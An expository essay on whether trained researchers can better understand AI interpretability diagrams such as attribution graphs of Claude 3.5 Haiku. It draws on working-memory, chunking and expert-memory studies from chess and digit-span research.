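# Can Trained People Understand More of What Happens Inside AI Models?

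## The question and what it takes to understand a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters. An automatic process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good, so the people who build a model don't initially know how it works. As Quanta Magazine explains in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can read every parameter and record how every component responds to a prompt, and still have little idea what the model will do with the next prompt.

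Researchers have therefore built tools that turn the numbers into labelled parts and diagrams. People still have to read the diagrams, which is slow. This could be because of a fixed limit of the human mind or because people have had little practice, since Anthropic, the AI company behind much of this work, published its current kind of diagram only in March 2025. Psychologists have likewise long asked how much of an apparent mental limit remains after years of training, in chess players and in people who memorise long strings of digits.

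### One small example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, completes the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model added "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending from a near-identical sentence in training. The answer is "Austin" either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which method it used.

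There they found activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. Single entries have long seemed hard to interpret. For example, one unit in an old image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* calls it the most famous case of its kind.

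Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a topic or a visual shape; one feature might stand for Texas. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, the tool looks for

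h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature, each a is the strength with which that feature is active, and nearly all the a's are zero. Training pushes the tool towards a sum that lands close to the original activations, and at the same time penalises it for using many features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method works on a full-scale commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For the Dallas question Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features, a cross-layer transcoder, which also stands in for part of the model's computation and so lets researchers trace how one feature feeds another. They name a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is active.

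A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out a computation. In the Dallas case, features for Dallas raise the activity of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" raise the activity of features that push the model towards naming a capital. The Texas and capital features then both raise the activity of features that push the model towards "Austin". The model therefore does go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

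To find all this, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output for one prompt. Its points (nodes) are mostly features, and each line (edge) has a number showing the influence of one on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates this number by multiplying the activity of the source feature by the strength of its connection to the target. If a Texas feature has activity 4 and a connection of strength 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target, and the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software then prunes the graph, typically cutting the number of points by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then groups features that play the same role, such as several Texas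 features, into a single box.

A diagram of boxes is only a hypothesis about the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the model's features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features barely changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

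The drawing leaves out a great deal. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) looked at the same question in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The paper's graph had 1,182 features. A published version made by hand keeps 21 of them, in five named groups, and only 30% of the influence from the input words to the answer passes through those groups.

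### A few hours per prompt

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers said that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits they saw, even on prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. This was an improvement on earlier circuit analysis, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes as typically taking substantial time and several researchers.

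The estimate has hardly changed since, partly because people keep reusing it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Birardi and Paulo, in a June 2026 version of their paper, give about two hours for an experienced reader. Both papers cite 2025 publications by Lindsey and co-authors for the number, and neither timed anyone. *Circuit Oracle*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, still refers to hours of manual analysis by experts. The main change is in the grouping step, which a language model can now do for roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph, according to Patel and colleagues.

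The large laboratories have meanwhile become somewhat less interested in this kind of reading. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from fully understanding mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If this lasts, fewer people will do the years of graph-reading needed to show what practice can achieve. The remark about the trained eye is suggestive, but it is the researchers' impression of their own work with their own tool, with no untrained group for comparison.

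### What counts as understanding

To find out whether people can understand a model, we need a testable definition of "understand". A workable one is based on what a person can do after studying the model. Someone who understands the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict when they will be active, and what the model will answer if somebody suppresses them or replaces them with another state's features. She can also explain them to a colleague who has never seen the graph, well enough that the colleague can make both kinds of prediction.

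The requirement about the colleague is there because experts in many trades make good judgements that they cannot put into words, and an interpretability researcher might learn to do the same with graphs. That skill would be useful, but other people could not check it or build on it.

A simulation test measures a person's understanding by having them predict what a model or one of its parts will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to written descriptions of single units, testing them by using them to predict how the units fire. Lindsey and colleagues' interference experiments are partly similar, because the researchers fixed their labels and groupings before they measured what interference did.

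Feeling that one understands a model is different from understanding it, and is a poor guide to whether one does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a rule that fit one experiment failed on the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This suggests that the model kept the rough size and got the last digit by adding 9 to itself. By the same rule, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Anyone who had stopped after the first experiment would have felt sure of the rule. Asma Ghandeharioun, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that many things in the field seem as if they must be true but turn out not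 to be on a closer look.

Understanding in this sense can also be limited to particular prompts. An attribution graph traces one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, describes this limitation. A person could pass every test about the Dallas example but fail a test of how the model generally stores facts. The review's list of open problems includes finding objective tasks that measure understanding and timing how long researchers take to get from a new behaviour to a correct explanation of it.

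### The argument for a fixed limit

The pessimistic case can be put in four lines.

1. A person can hold only about four units in mind at a time.
2. To understand a mechanism, a person must hold all its interacting parts in mind at once.
3. Important mechanisms in large models have more parts than that.
4. So people cannot understand them.

Four is a common estimate of how many units working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking, can hold, and this section accepts it for now. The conclusion follows only if a "unit" in the first line is the same thing as a "part" in the next two. If learning can bind twenty parts into one unit, a person limited to four units might still be able to hold a mechanism with eighty parts in mind. The boxes in the Dallas diagram group parts in a similar way on paper, and the hand-made Gemma version, with five groups,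 comes close to the supposed limit. But that version discards most of the influence, and we can't assume that a trained reader's mental groupings would lose less.

The argument depends more on the requirement that a person hold everything in mind *at once* than on the number four, though the requirement gets less attention. People follow long proofs one line at a time. A reader can also check the main Dallas route in steps, verifying the link from Dallas to Texas and putting it aside before checking the link from Texas to Austin. This wouldn't be possible for a mechanism in which the effect of each part depended on the state of all the others. How many important mechanisms are like this is an empirical question about models that facts about human memory can't settle.

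The raw number of parts supports the pessimist's view. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, even in relatively simple contexts. They also report that many of the features active on a given prompt are "boring". On an addition problem, many represent only that the text is about numbers, or push the model towards answering with some number. These features are essential to the output but explain little about how the model arrives at the right number, so a count of all active features overstates what a reader has to keep track of. Cammarata is even more hopeful, and holds that people can now understand most single units in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, being able to read most parts is a real gain, but it does not reduce the number of parts that interact.

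### Four kinds of obstacle

Even if every premise were true, the argument would establish only one of the four kinds of obstacle that could leave a researcher puzzled after two hours with a graph. Training affects each kind differently.

A capacity limit arises when a person must hold too many things in mind at once. A pruned attribution graph often contains hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as too much to interpret at once. Training probably cannot add many slots to working memory, but in principle it could help people fit more into each slot or teach them to study a mechanism in stages.

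A reader faces a knowledge limit when there is little material to read but they don't know the patterns that would make it readable. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature whose function is to make the model say "capital". On the Dallas prompt it is active on the word "is", so a newcomer would label it a detector for "is". In other sentences it is active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital". Someone who has seen a few dozen similar features will suspect its function on sight. Of the four obstacles, this is the one training can most clearly reduce, though perhaps only up to a point. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a network may use concepts for which people have no words.

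There can also be a labour limit, when people can understand each step but don't have time to work through them all. By the time of the 2025 review, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs. Reading them all at one to two hours each would take one person between three and a half and seven working years. Each graph covers only a single output, and current models write thousands of words while working out a hard answer. Training can cut the time per graph, but no plausible speed-up would let readers keep up with the amount there is to read.

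An evidence limit arises when the tool shows the model's workings incompletely or wrongly. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In their graph of how the model did this, the word "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention, the process that moves information between words, which their method takes as given and doesn't explain. Even a perfectly skilled reader could not find the missing influence in that graph. Gaps like this are common enough that Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's newer tool turns activations into ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read but sometimes contain false details, in one case a "white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the text. Training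 cannot recover what a tool leaves out, but it can teach people where a tool tends to fail and which further experiment to run before they believe its output.

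## How chunking raises the amount held in working memory

The pessimistic argument begins with the claim that a person can hold only about four units in mind at once. Seventy years of memory experiments support that number fairly well, but they also show that learning changes how much one unit can contain. For someone facing a diagram with hundreds of points, that finding matters more than the limit on the number of units.

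### Seven or four

The best-known estimate of how much working memory can hold is about seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, drew it from tests in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), seven ordinary digits, or five random one-syllable words.

Miller concluded that the number of items limits immediate memory, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. An ordinary digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who can hold seven digits, or 23 bits, would manage only two or three words, but people manage five. Miller called the items chunks. A chunk is a group of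 elements that a person holds and recalls as one unit because learning has linked them.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and put the limit at about four chunks, with averages between three and five. The two estimates differ mainly because people who hear seven digits have time to repeat them silently and group them, so they may be holding only three or four groups. Cowan relied on experiments that make this hard, for instance by flashing up too many objects to rehearse, or by having people repeat one word while they memorise. Without such controls, someone who sees the letters FBICBSIBMIRS and notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four units to hold, but an experimenter who missed the grouping would record a memory span of twelve.

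*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) lists several estimates above four, between five and eight. In its experiments, people remembered more coloured squares when they saw them for five seconds than for about a tenth of a second, which suggests that they used the extra time to chunk. Morra and colleagues also argue that the task itself can take up one unit, because people have to keep in mind what to do with the squares. If so, a researcher working something out from a graph can hold less of it in mind than the limit suggests. But whether the limit is four or seven makes little difference when the graph has hundreds of points.

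### Packing more into each unit

Miller describes a demonstration by the psychologist Sidney Smith. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, more than any of Smith's volunteers could repeat after one hearing. Splitting it into threes gives 101 000 100 111 001 110. There are only eight possible triples, so each can be replaced by its own digit from 0 to 7. The sequence then becomes 504716, which most people can remember.

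Smith taught codes of this kind to 20 people for five or ten minutes each. All of them improved, but by less than the calculated amount. Miller thought this was because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could hold 12 coded digits, so when each stood for three binary digits, he could recall 36 binary digits. With longer groups he reached about 40.

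The same probably applies to reading a model's internals. A written key to common types of feature won't save much room in working memory if readers have to stop and consult it. They need to recognise the types on sight, and a few minutes of instruction didn't get Smith's volunteers that far even with a very simple code.

### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Chess provided the classic evidence that experts chunk material from their own field. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. The middle-game positions came from games between advanced players and had 24 to 26 pieces. For comparison, Chase and Simon moved the pieces in some positions to random squares.

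The table gives averages after a single look at a real position. The last two rows are for the middle game, and their averages include some misplaced pieces.

| | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, end game | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Number of chunks | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

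Skill made no difference on the shuffled boards, and all three players did worse on them than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage on real positions didn't come simply from a better memory. It didn't come from remembering whole games he had studied either, because in a further test he recognised four of nine positions from a puzzle book and recalled those barely better than the rest (83% against 79%).

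Chase and Simon inferred that masters hold about as many chunks as anyone else, but that each chunk contains several pieces. A master who has room for five chunks and recalls 20 pieces must have four or five pieces in each.

Chase and Simon used timing to find the chunks. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they put down a few pieces, glanced back, and put down a few more. Pieces from the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause during recall as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour and type, while pieces on either side of a long pause had little more in common than expected by chance. More than three-quarters of the master's multi-piece chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters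 of pieces of one colour.

Chase and Simon admitted that the last row of the table is a problem for the inference. They had expected the number of chunks to be the same at every level of skill, but the master recalled about 45% more chunks than the beginner. His chunks were also about 30% larger. He may have organised chunks into larger groups, or he may have filled gaps by working out where pieces usually stand, which the timing method could wrongly count as memory.

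Three players are too few to settle this. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, repeated much of the experiment with 25 rated players and 25 people who didn't know how the pieces move. They counted pieces as a chunk only if a person recalled them together on two separate attempts. On real positions, the players recalled more chunks than the non-players (2.7 against 1.0), and their largest chunks were bigger (4.6 pieces against 2.6). Among the rated players, chess rating had a correlation of 0.60 with the size of the largest chunk but only 0.29 with the number of chunks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 25. So there is better evidence for Chase and Simon's inference that stronger players recall larger chunks than for their inference that all players recall the same number.

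Gong and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing about chess formed small groups, mostly of pieces that looked alike or stood together. Relations of attack and defence appeared about twice as often in chess players' chunks as in theirs. In chemistry, *Visual chunking as a strategy for spatial thinking in STEM* (Stieff, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that even people with no chemistry training were better at spotting a colour change in a drawing of a molecule when the change fell inside a group of atoms that chemists treat as a unit. A good layout can therefore help newcomers to chunk, but they can't learn from it what a group does.

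### Why experts still do better on shuffled boards

Experts keep some of their memory advantage even when the material is random. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected 55 experiments in chess, music, programming, sport and other fields, and experts beat less skilled people on random material in 49 of them. Chase and Simon tested one master on very few shuffled boards, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Their result with shuffled boards became a textbook fact, and Stieff and colleagues still cite it as showing that experts lose their whole advantage.

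Across the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41. Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. Expertise would therefore account for between 8% and 17% of the differences in recall.

The small advantage that chess experts keep on shuffled boards helps decide between theories. Some psychologists hold that an expert perceives a position as an undivided whole, or remembers it through a high-level description such as the name of an opening. A shuffled board has no meaningful whole and no opening, so if they are right, experts should do no better on it than anyone else. If experts instead know many small chunks, they should keep a little of their advantage, because shuffling sometimes puts two rooks side by side or a few pawns in a row, and people who know more small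 patterns will notice more of them.

The musicians' results fit this explanation too. Their correlation was the highest, at 0.69, but most of their tests used only five notes with nine possible positions for each, so even random sequences often contained something familiar. These results don't rule out larger structures, and Sala and Gobet think experts use both small and large ones.

Small chunks would help interpretability if graphs are like chessboards in this respect. A researcher who had learned many small patterns would recognize some of them even in a circuit that nobody had studied before, where an ability to take in whole familiar circuits would be little help. The programming studies, which are the nearest comparison, shuffled the lines of a program but left each line intact, and the correlation was 0.36.

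### Twenty-four elements as five units

Imagine a chess position with 24 pieces. A beginner sees 24 separate things and, with room for four, remembers four of them, which is about what Chase and Simon's beginner managed. An expert might see this instead:

- White's castled king with a rook, a knight and three pawns (6 pieces)
- Black's castled king with the same defenders (6)
- five pawns locked together in the centre (5)
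- White's queen, other rook, bishop and other knight, all aimed at Black's king (4)
- Black's queen, other rook and bishop, still on the back row (3)

That makes five units averaging 4.8 pieces each. If the expert has room for all five in working memory, she can rebuild the whole board. If she has room for only four, she still places 18 to 21 pieces.

Real chunks seem to be smaller than this. The first four chunks that Chase and Simon's master recalled from middle-game positions averaged 3.8, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.3 pieces, which is fewer than 12 in total, but he placed about 16 correctly. Either he had more than four units available or something else helped him. Partly for this reason, template theory, a later extension of Chase and Simon's account, adds larger structures in long-term memory.

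A chunk can also take up more room than a single item. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and Cowan that compared single words with pairs of words people had learned to associate. When people couldn't rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, whether single words or pairs. When they had to repeat a list in exact order, they did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs. The limit seemed to be eight words in either case, so chunking didn't help them recall more.

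A reader could also chunk a drawing of a language model's attention, in which each line joins a word to an earlier word that it takes information from. If the drawing has 24 strong lines, a newcomer sees 24 separate lines. An experienced reader might see five groups: eight lines that each go to the word just before, six that go from a repeated word to whatever followed it last time, five that go to the first word of the text, three that join verbs to their subjects, and two that join pronouns to names. With the text in front of her, she could redraw all 24 lines by remembering those five facts.

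The numbers in this example are invented, and applying the chess findings to circuits is an analogy. The analogy would be easy to test by showing experienced researchers and newcomers real and shuffled graphs for five seconds each.

A chess player who recognises a rook knows what it can do, because the rules fix its moves. A familiar attention pattern, by contrast, shows where information came from but not what the model did with it. A reader could recognise and remember the pattern perfectly and still be wrong about its role. A memory test wouldn't expose this mistake, but a simulation test might.

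Chunking also doesn't bring all 24 elements into working memory at once. Chase and Simon suggest that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory when she needs them. Retrieving pieces this way is enough to rebuild a board, but it may not be enough to understand a mechanism in which details inside one chunk change the effect of details inside another.

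### Can training add more units?

Another way round the limit would be to train working memory itself, so that a person could hold eight units instead of four. Psychologists have tested this many times by having one group practise memory tasks for some hours while a control group does something else or nothing. Both groups then take tests that neither has practised.

Working-memory training mostly improves the tasks people practise. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies, in which training raised scores on the practised tasks, or very similar ones, by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past nearly 80% of untrained people. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations on other working-memory tasks and below 0.1 on reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

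More recent work has found much the same. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) pooled 52 comparisons with 3,737 people, excluding tasks that closely resembled the training. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. If people's capacities typically differ from the average by about one unit, the gain is about a fifth of a unit. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024), which combined six earlier meta-analyses, also found a small improvement. Some of these gains could come from better strategies rather than greater capacity.

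Most of these programmes are short. The 87 studies included training totals of around 10 or 12 hours, so they can't show what ten years of training would do. But chess players spend years holding positions in mind, and their advantage still shrinks sharply when the pieces are shuffled. An interpretability team with a hundred hours for training would do better to practise on graphs than to do general memory exercises.

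### How neurons might form chunks

None of these experiments explains how a brain with room for four things could store a chunk. *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2026) offers one possible mechanism, using a simulated network of neurons. Each item in memory is a cluster of neurons that fires in short bursts. A burst briefly strengthens the connections within the cluster, which lets it fire again after the others have fired. With too many clusters, some go too long between bursts and drop out of memory. In the simulation, four out of six items stayed in memory.

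Zhong and colleagues then added "chunking clusters". A short pause after the third item switches on one of these clusters, which silences the three items before the pause. Those items leave a slower trace in their connections for tens of seconds. When the chunking cluster later falls silent, its three items start firing again. With chunking clusters, the network recovered all six items and never had more than four clusters active at once.

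Opening a chunk takes up room, however, because the network has to keep the labels of the chunks it hasn't opened. With two chunks of three, it holds three items and one label, which makes four. It can do slightly better by grouping the groups. Eight items can form four pairs, and the pairs can form two larger groups. To reach one pair, the network holds its two items, the label of the neighbouring pair and the label of the other large group, which again makes four. Each extra level of pairing doubles the number of items and uses one more unit of capacity. If C is the basic capacity, the most the network can store and recover is therefore

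2^(C−1)

which is 8 when C is 4.

There is some evidence from people. In recordings from epilepsy patients watching film clips, certain neurons fired at each cut, and about 130 milliseconds later the average activity of the other recorded neurons dipped and then climbed, as the theory predicts. Zhong and colleagues also reanalysed an old experiment on remembering strings of words. As the strings became more like normal English, the longest string people could recall without error levelled off at about eight words. But Zhong and colleagues built much of their model's mechanism in by hand, including the signals that switch chunking clusters on and off. The editors of eLife, which published the work, call the mathematics solid and the robustness tests incomplete. In another simulation, *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025), the network instead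 learned its storage strategy through reward.

The limit of eight applies only to groups formed on the spot. Chase and Simon's master could place 16 pieces because he had known castled kings and pawn chains for years and could remember each as a single item. If the theory is right, a newcomer who sorts the features of an unfamiliar graph into groups as she goes can at best double what she holds in her head, from four to eight. To hold more, she would have to know some of the groups beforehand or keep them written down in front of her.

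## How experts use long-term memory while they work

Chunking can't be the whole explanation of expert memory. In Chase and Simon's account, working memory holds a label for each chunk, so a second task that fills working memory should push the labels out and ruin recall. Guida, Gobet and Nicolas cite several experiments in *Functional cerebral reorganization* (2013) in which such tasks had almost no effect on experts' recall. In one, from 1976, the psychologist Neil Charness gave chess players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and their recall suffered only slightly.

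The players must have stored the positions somewhere safer than working memory. Long-term memory was the obvious candidate, but psychologists thought storing information there took too long. *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000) notes that, according to chunking theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, while a chess master needs only five seconds to take in a whole board. The best evidence that people can store things in long-term memory much faster came from a student who practised remembering digits.

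### From 7 digits to 80

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes an undergraduate, SF, whose memory and intelligence were average for a college student. (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon first reported his case in the journal *Science*.) An experimenter read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. SF described what he had been thinking after each list. Over two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80, four times the previous record.

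SF spent the first four days repeating the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth he began to turn groups of digits into running times, and his span jumped. He was a long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group didn't work as a time, he used an age or a date. He remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. After about 100 sessions he could code 95% of the digits in these ways, most of them as running times.

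Chase and Ericsson tested his explanation by changing the lists. When they removed every group that could be a running time, his span fell from about 16 digits to 13. It would probably have fallen further if he hadn't adapted, for example by remembering 564 as 6:04 and noting the conversion. When they used only running times, his span rose from about 15 digits to 19.5.

With the code alone, he could have remembered about 16 digits, or four groups of four. He remembered slightly more by repeating the last few digits to himself, but then he began to lose track of the order of the groups. On day 32 he started sorting the groups into larger sets, and on day 109, when those sets also became too long, he divided them again. For 80 digits he used 22 groups arranged in at least three levels, and he never put more than four groups together.

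SF chose this arrangement before he heard the first digit, so every group already had an address, such as "middle group of the second set". When he heard 3492, he linked the near-record mile to the current address. To recall the list, he went through the addresses in order, and each one brought back its running time. Chase and Ericsson call the set of addresses a retrieval structure, which is a learned set of cues that lets an expert store new information in long-term memory and get it back quickly. The ancient method of loci works the same way, with places along a familiar route as the addresses.

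Another volunteer's results suggest that the addresses were essential. She invented a code as good as SF's, in which 9365342 was 3:42 p.m. on September 3, 1965, but she grouped the digits as she went, without a fixed arrangement. She improved as quickly as SF up to about 18 digits, then stopped improving, and gave up after about a hundred hours.

### What interference and letters revealed

If SF's digits were in long-term memory, a distraction after the list should do little harm. Chase and Ericsson had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list. He lost little except the last group, which he had been repeating to himself. Copying shapes for 20 seconds made no difference. But when he had to repeat a random letter after each group, while the digits were still arriving, his span fell by 35%, from about 32 digits to about 21. He therefore needed working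 memory to code each group, but not to keep it afterwards. At the end of an hour's session he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard that day, whereas most people remember almost none.

Ericsson (1988) reports in *Skilled Memory and Expertise* that expert runners who code four digits as a running time can reliably recall only the first two from the code alone. People with exceptional memory spans also notice other patterns and relations among the digits. A researcher who gives a feature a short label could likewise remember the label but forget the details that matter for a prediction.

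After three months of practice, Chase and Ericsson tested SF on consonants. His span was about six, which is normal. His working memory had not grown, and his skill didn't help with material he couldn't turn into running times, ages or dates. He kept improving with digits. He had essentially finished the code and the arrangement within the first 100 hours, and after that he mainly became faster at using them. Another runner who used this kind of system, DD, reached 104 digits after about 865 sessions (Richman, Staszewski and Simon, 1995, *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV*).

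### Teaching the code

SF had to invent his method, but *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory* (Kliegl, Smith and colleagues, 1987) describes two students in Berlin, SP and BB, who were taught a complete one. Both learned a fixed route of Berlin landmarks where they could mentally place what they had to remember. SP also learned the dates of 100 historical events. To remember 492, he could think of 1492 and picture Columbus at the botanical garden, one of the landmarks. BB learned a noun for every pair of digits from 00 to 99.

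| | SF | SP | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the method | his own invention | lessons | lessons |
| Code | running times, ages, dates | three digits as a historical date | two digits as a noun |
| Addresses | groups within groups | 30 landmarks | 40 landmarks |
| Material | any digits | only digits from 25 known dates | any digits |
| Time per digit | 1 second | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Longest list | about 80 digits | 90 digits | 80 digits |
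| Practice | over 250 hours | 86 sessions | 70 sessions |

The two students seem to have matched SF in about a third of the time, but they had easier tasks. SP's lists contained only 25 different triplets, all of which he knew well. Each triplet therefore carried about 4.6 bits instead of the usual 10, so his 90 digits contained about as much information as 42 random ones. On ordinary random digits, his span was only 10. BB could handle any digits, but an 80-digit list took nearly seven minutes to appear on his screen, while SF would have heard a list that long in 80 seconds. At two seconds per digit, BB recalled only about six pairs. The session counts also leave out the time both men spent tutoring other people in the landmark technique.

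Even so, the lessons worked quickly when there was no time pressure. In his seventh session, SP first tried combining dates with landmarks and recalled 72 of 75 digits. BB had earlier done 300 ordinary digit-span trials without improving. Kliegl and colleagues conclude that a code and a set of addresses are easy to learn, and that only speed takes long practice. This fits what Chase and Ericsson found when they taught SF's system to another runner. After 75 hours, the runner was only slightly ahead of where SF had been at that point.

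Teaching therefore mostly spares people the time spent looking for a method and the risk of never finding one. SF took 109 days to work out his full arrangement, and the woman who coded digits as dates never found one. This is encouraging for interpretability, since a researcher can study a graph at her own pace and might not need SF's speed. But the comparison rests on a few people and on a task that involves no reasoning.

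### Two theories of expert memory

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended these ideas from memory for digits to expertise in general. They proposed that experts keep information they need for the current task in long-term memory, and reach it through retrieval structures and links to what they already know. They called this long-term working memory. Delaney (2018) stresses in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* that it is a learned skill rather than an extra memory store. Experts have to anticipate how they will need a piece of information later and attach cues to it that will be available then. For chess, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed a retrieval structure based on the 64 squares of the board.

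*Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) develops a rival account, template theory. When a player repeatedly meets similar positions, some of her chunks grow into templates, which are large patterns of perhaps 12 pieces with slots for the details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the pawns and leave a slot for a bishop that can stand on either of two squares. Learning a new chunk takes seconds, but filling a slot takes about a fifth of a second, so a player who recognises the template can store a new position almost at a glance.

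Both theories' main claim, as Guida and colleagues put it, is that experts build knowledge structures that let them store information in long-term memory quickly and reliably, which makes their working memory look larger than it is. Both theories therefore explain why interference does so little harm, and that finding doesn't favor either one.

The two theories differ over what the expert has ready before seeing or hearing the material. SF had his addresses in place before the first digit, and they could hold any digits. If chess masters had a similar structure for the 64 squares, they should be able to fill it with any position, given enough time. In template theory, a player can use a template only after recognising something familiar, so a strange position should stay hard to remember however long she looks at it.

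Gobet collects evidence that strange positions do stay hard:

- After a full minute with a random position, masters recall no more than 70% of the pieces.
- When masters followed a game by ear, without a board, they could later place over 90% of the pieces, even if the moves were random but legal. When the moves could break the rules, they placed about 20%.
- Players who see or hear the pieces one at a time remember more if the order follows natural chunks than if it is scrambled.

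Ericsson and Kintsch explain the results for random positions by saying that these positions contain few meaningful patterns to store. Gobet objects that familiar patterns then account for masters' memory, and the 64-square structure explains nothing. He is defending his own theory, but the objection seems right for chess. He accepts that retrieval structures explain the memory of digit experts and of waiters who memorise orders, because these people set out to improve their memory and knew in advance what form the material would take. Some chess evidence also fits Ericsson and Kintsch's proposal well, since masters can quickly report what stands on any square of a position they have memorised.

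Delaney, who has worked with Ericsson, replies that retrieval structures in long-term working memory are sets of cues and were never meant to have slots. These cues pick out a memory only in combination with other cues, such as how recent the memory is. He concedes that the theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague, and calls for a version precise enough to run as a computer model, as template theory already does.

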